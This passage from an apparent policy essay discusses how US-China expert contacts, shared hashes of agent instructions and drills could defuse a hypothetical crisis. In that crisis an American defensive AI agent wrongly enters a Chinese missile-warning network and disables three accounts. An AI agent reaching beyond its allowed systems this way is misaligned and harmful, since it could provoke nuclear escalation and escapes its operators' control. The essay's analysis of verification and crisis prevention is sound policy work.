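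The best evidence may be military movements rather than anything about the AI. A country about to launch a nuclear attack would normally prepare some of its forces, for example by sending more submarines to sea. China can watch ports and airfields with its own satellites, and if nothing has changed, an imminent attack is less likely. Nuclear specialists would have to make this judgement. They could not rule out that the Americans had been looking for weaknesses to use next year. That would be espionage rather than an attack, but it would worry China's leaders.

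Distrust between the two countries makes all of this harder. When Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. A Chinese leader who hears that an American AI system has entered a warning network by mistake will remember both, just as Americans remembered earlier Chinese spying when they heard about a weather balloon.

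### What earlier contact between experts could change

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. Talks between AI and nuclear specialists would help in only some parts of the hypothetical incident.

Earlier contact between experts could make the American story more plausible. Chinese leaders would presumably ask their own AI experts whether a defensive agent could get into a warning station's systems by mistake. An expert who had spent years discussing such failures with foreign colleagues could say that agents do this and explain what traces they usually leave. The agent in the example disabled three accounts and made no attempt to hide, whereas a competent attacker would probably have stayed quiet until the attack. Chinese leaders are also more likely to believe this from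 a Chinese scientist than from an American official.

Experts could also agree in advance on what evidence to send. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Incident records could suit this well, because the two sides can decide which times, addresses and actions to include without discussing how any model works.

The United States could also give China a cryptographic hash of its defensive agents' instructions every month. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The hash alone would reveal nothing useful about the instructions. After an incident, the Americans could show the instructions, and Chinese engineers could calculate their hash and compare it with the one already received, to confirm that nobody had written the instructions afterwards as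 an excuse.

This would make a false story harder to prepare, but it would not prove that the agent was following those instructions at the time of the incident. The Americans might also have another agent with different instructions, or refuse to reveal any instructions. Nuclear specialists would need to say which networks matter enough to justify the effort, and neither country will want to give the other a complete list. The two countries might instead agree on general categories, such as missile warning and launch orders, and tell their AI developers to keep agents away from any network that seems to fit one.

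Drills would probably be more useful than any of this. Officials could simulate an incident at three in the morning, without warning the duty staff, and measure how long a message takes to get from an AI company in California to a Chinese officer and back. The first drill would probably go badly, but that would be much easier to explain to the leadership than a failure during a real incident.

Expert exchange would not help if China's leaders chose not to answer, as they did in 2023, or if the Americans were lying. In the second case, experts who had vouched that an accident was plausible would have helped deceive their own government, which would be unlikely to listen to them again.
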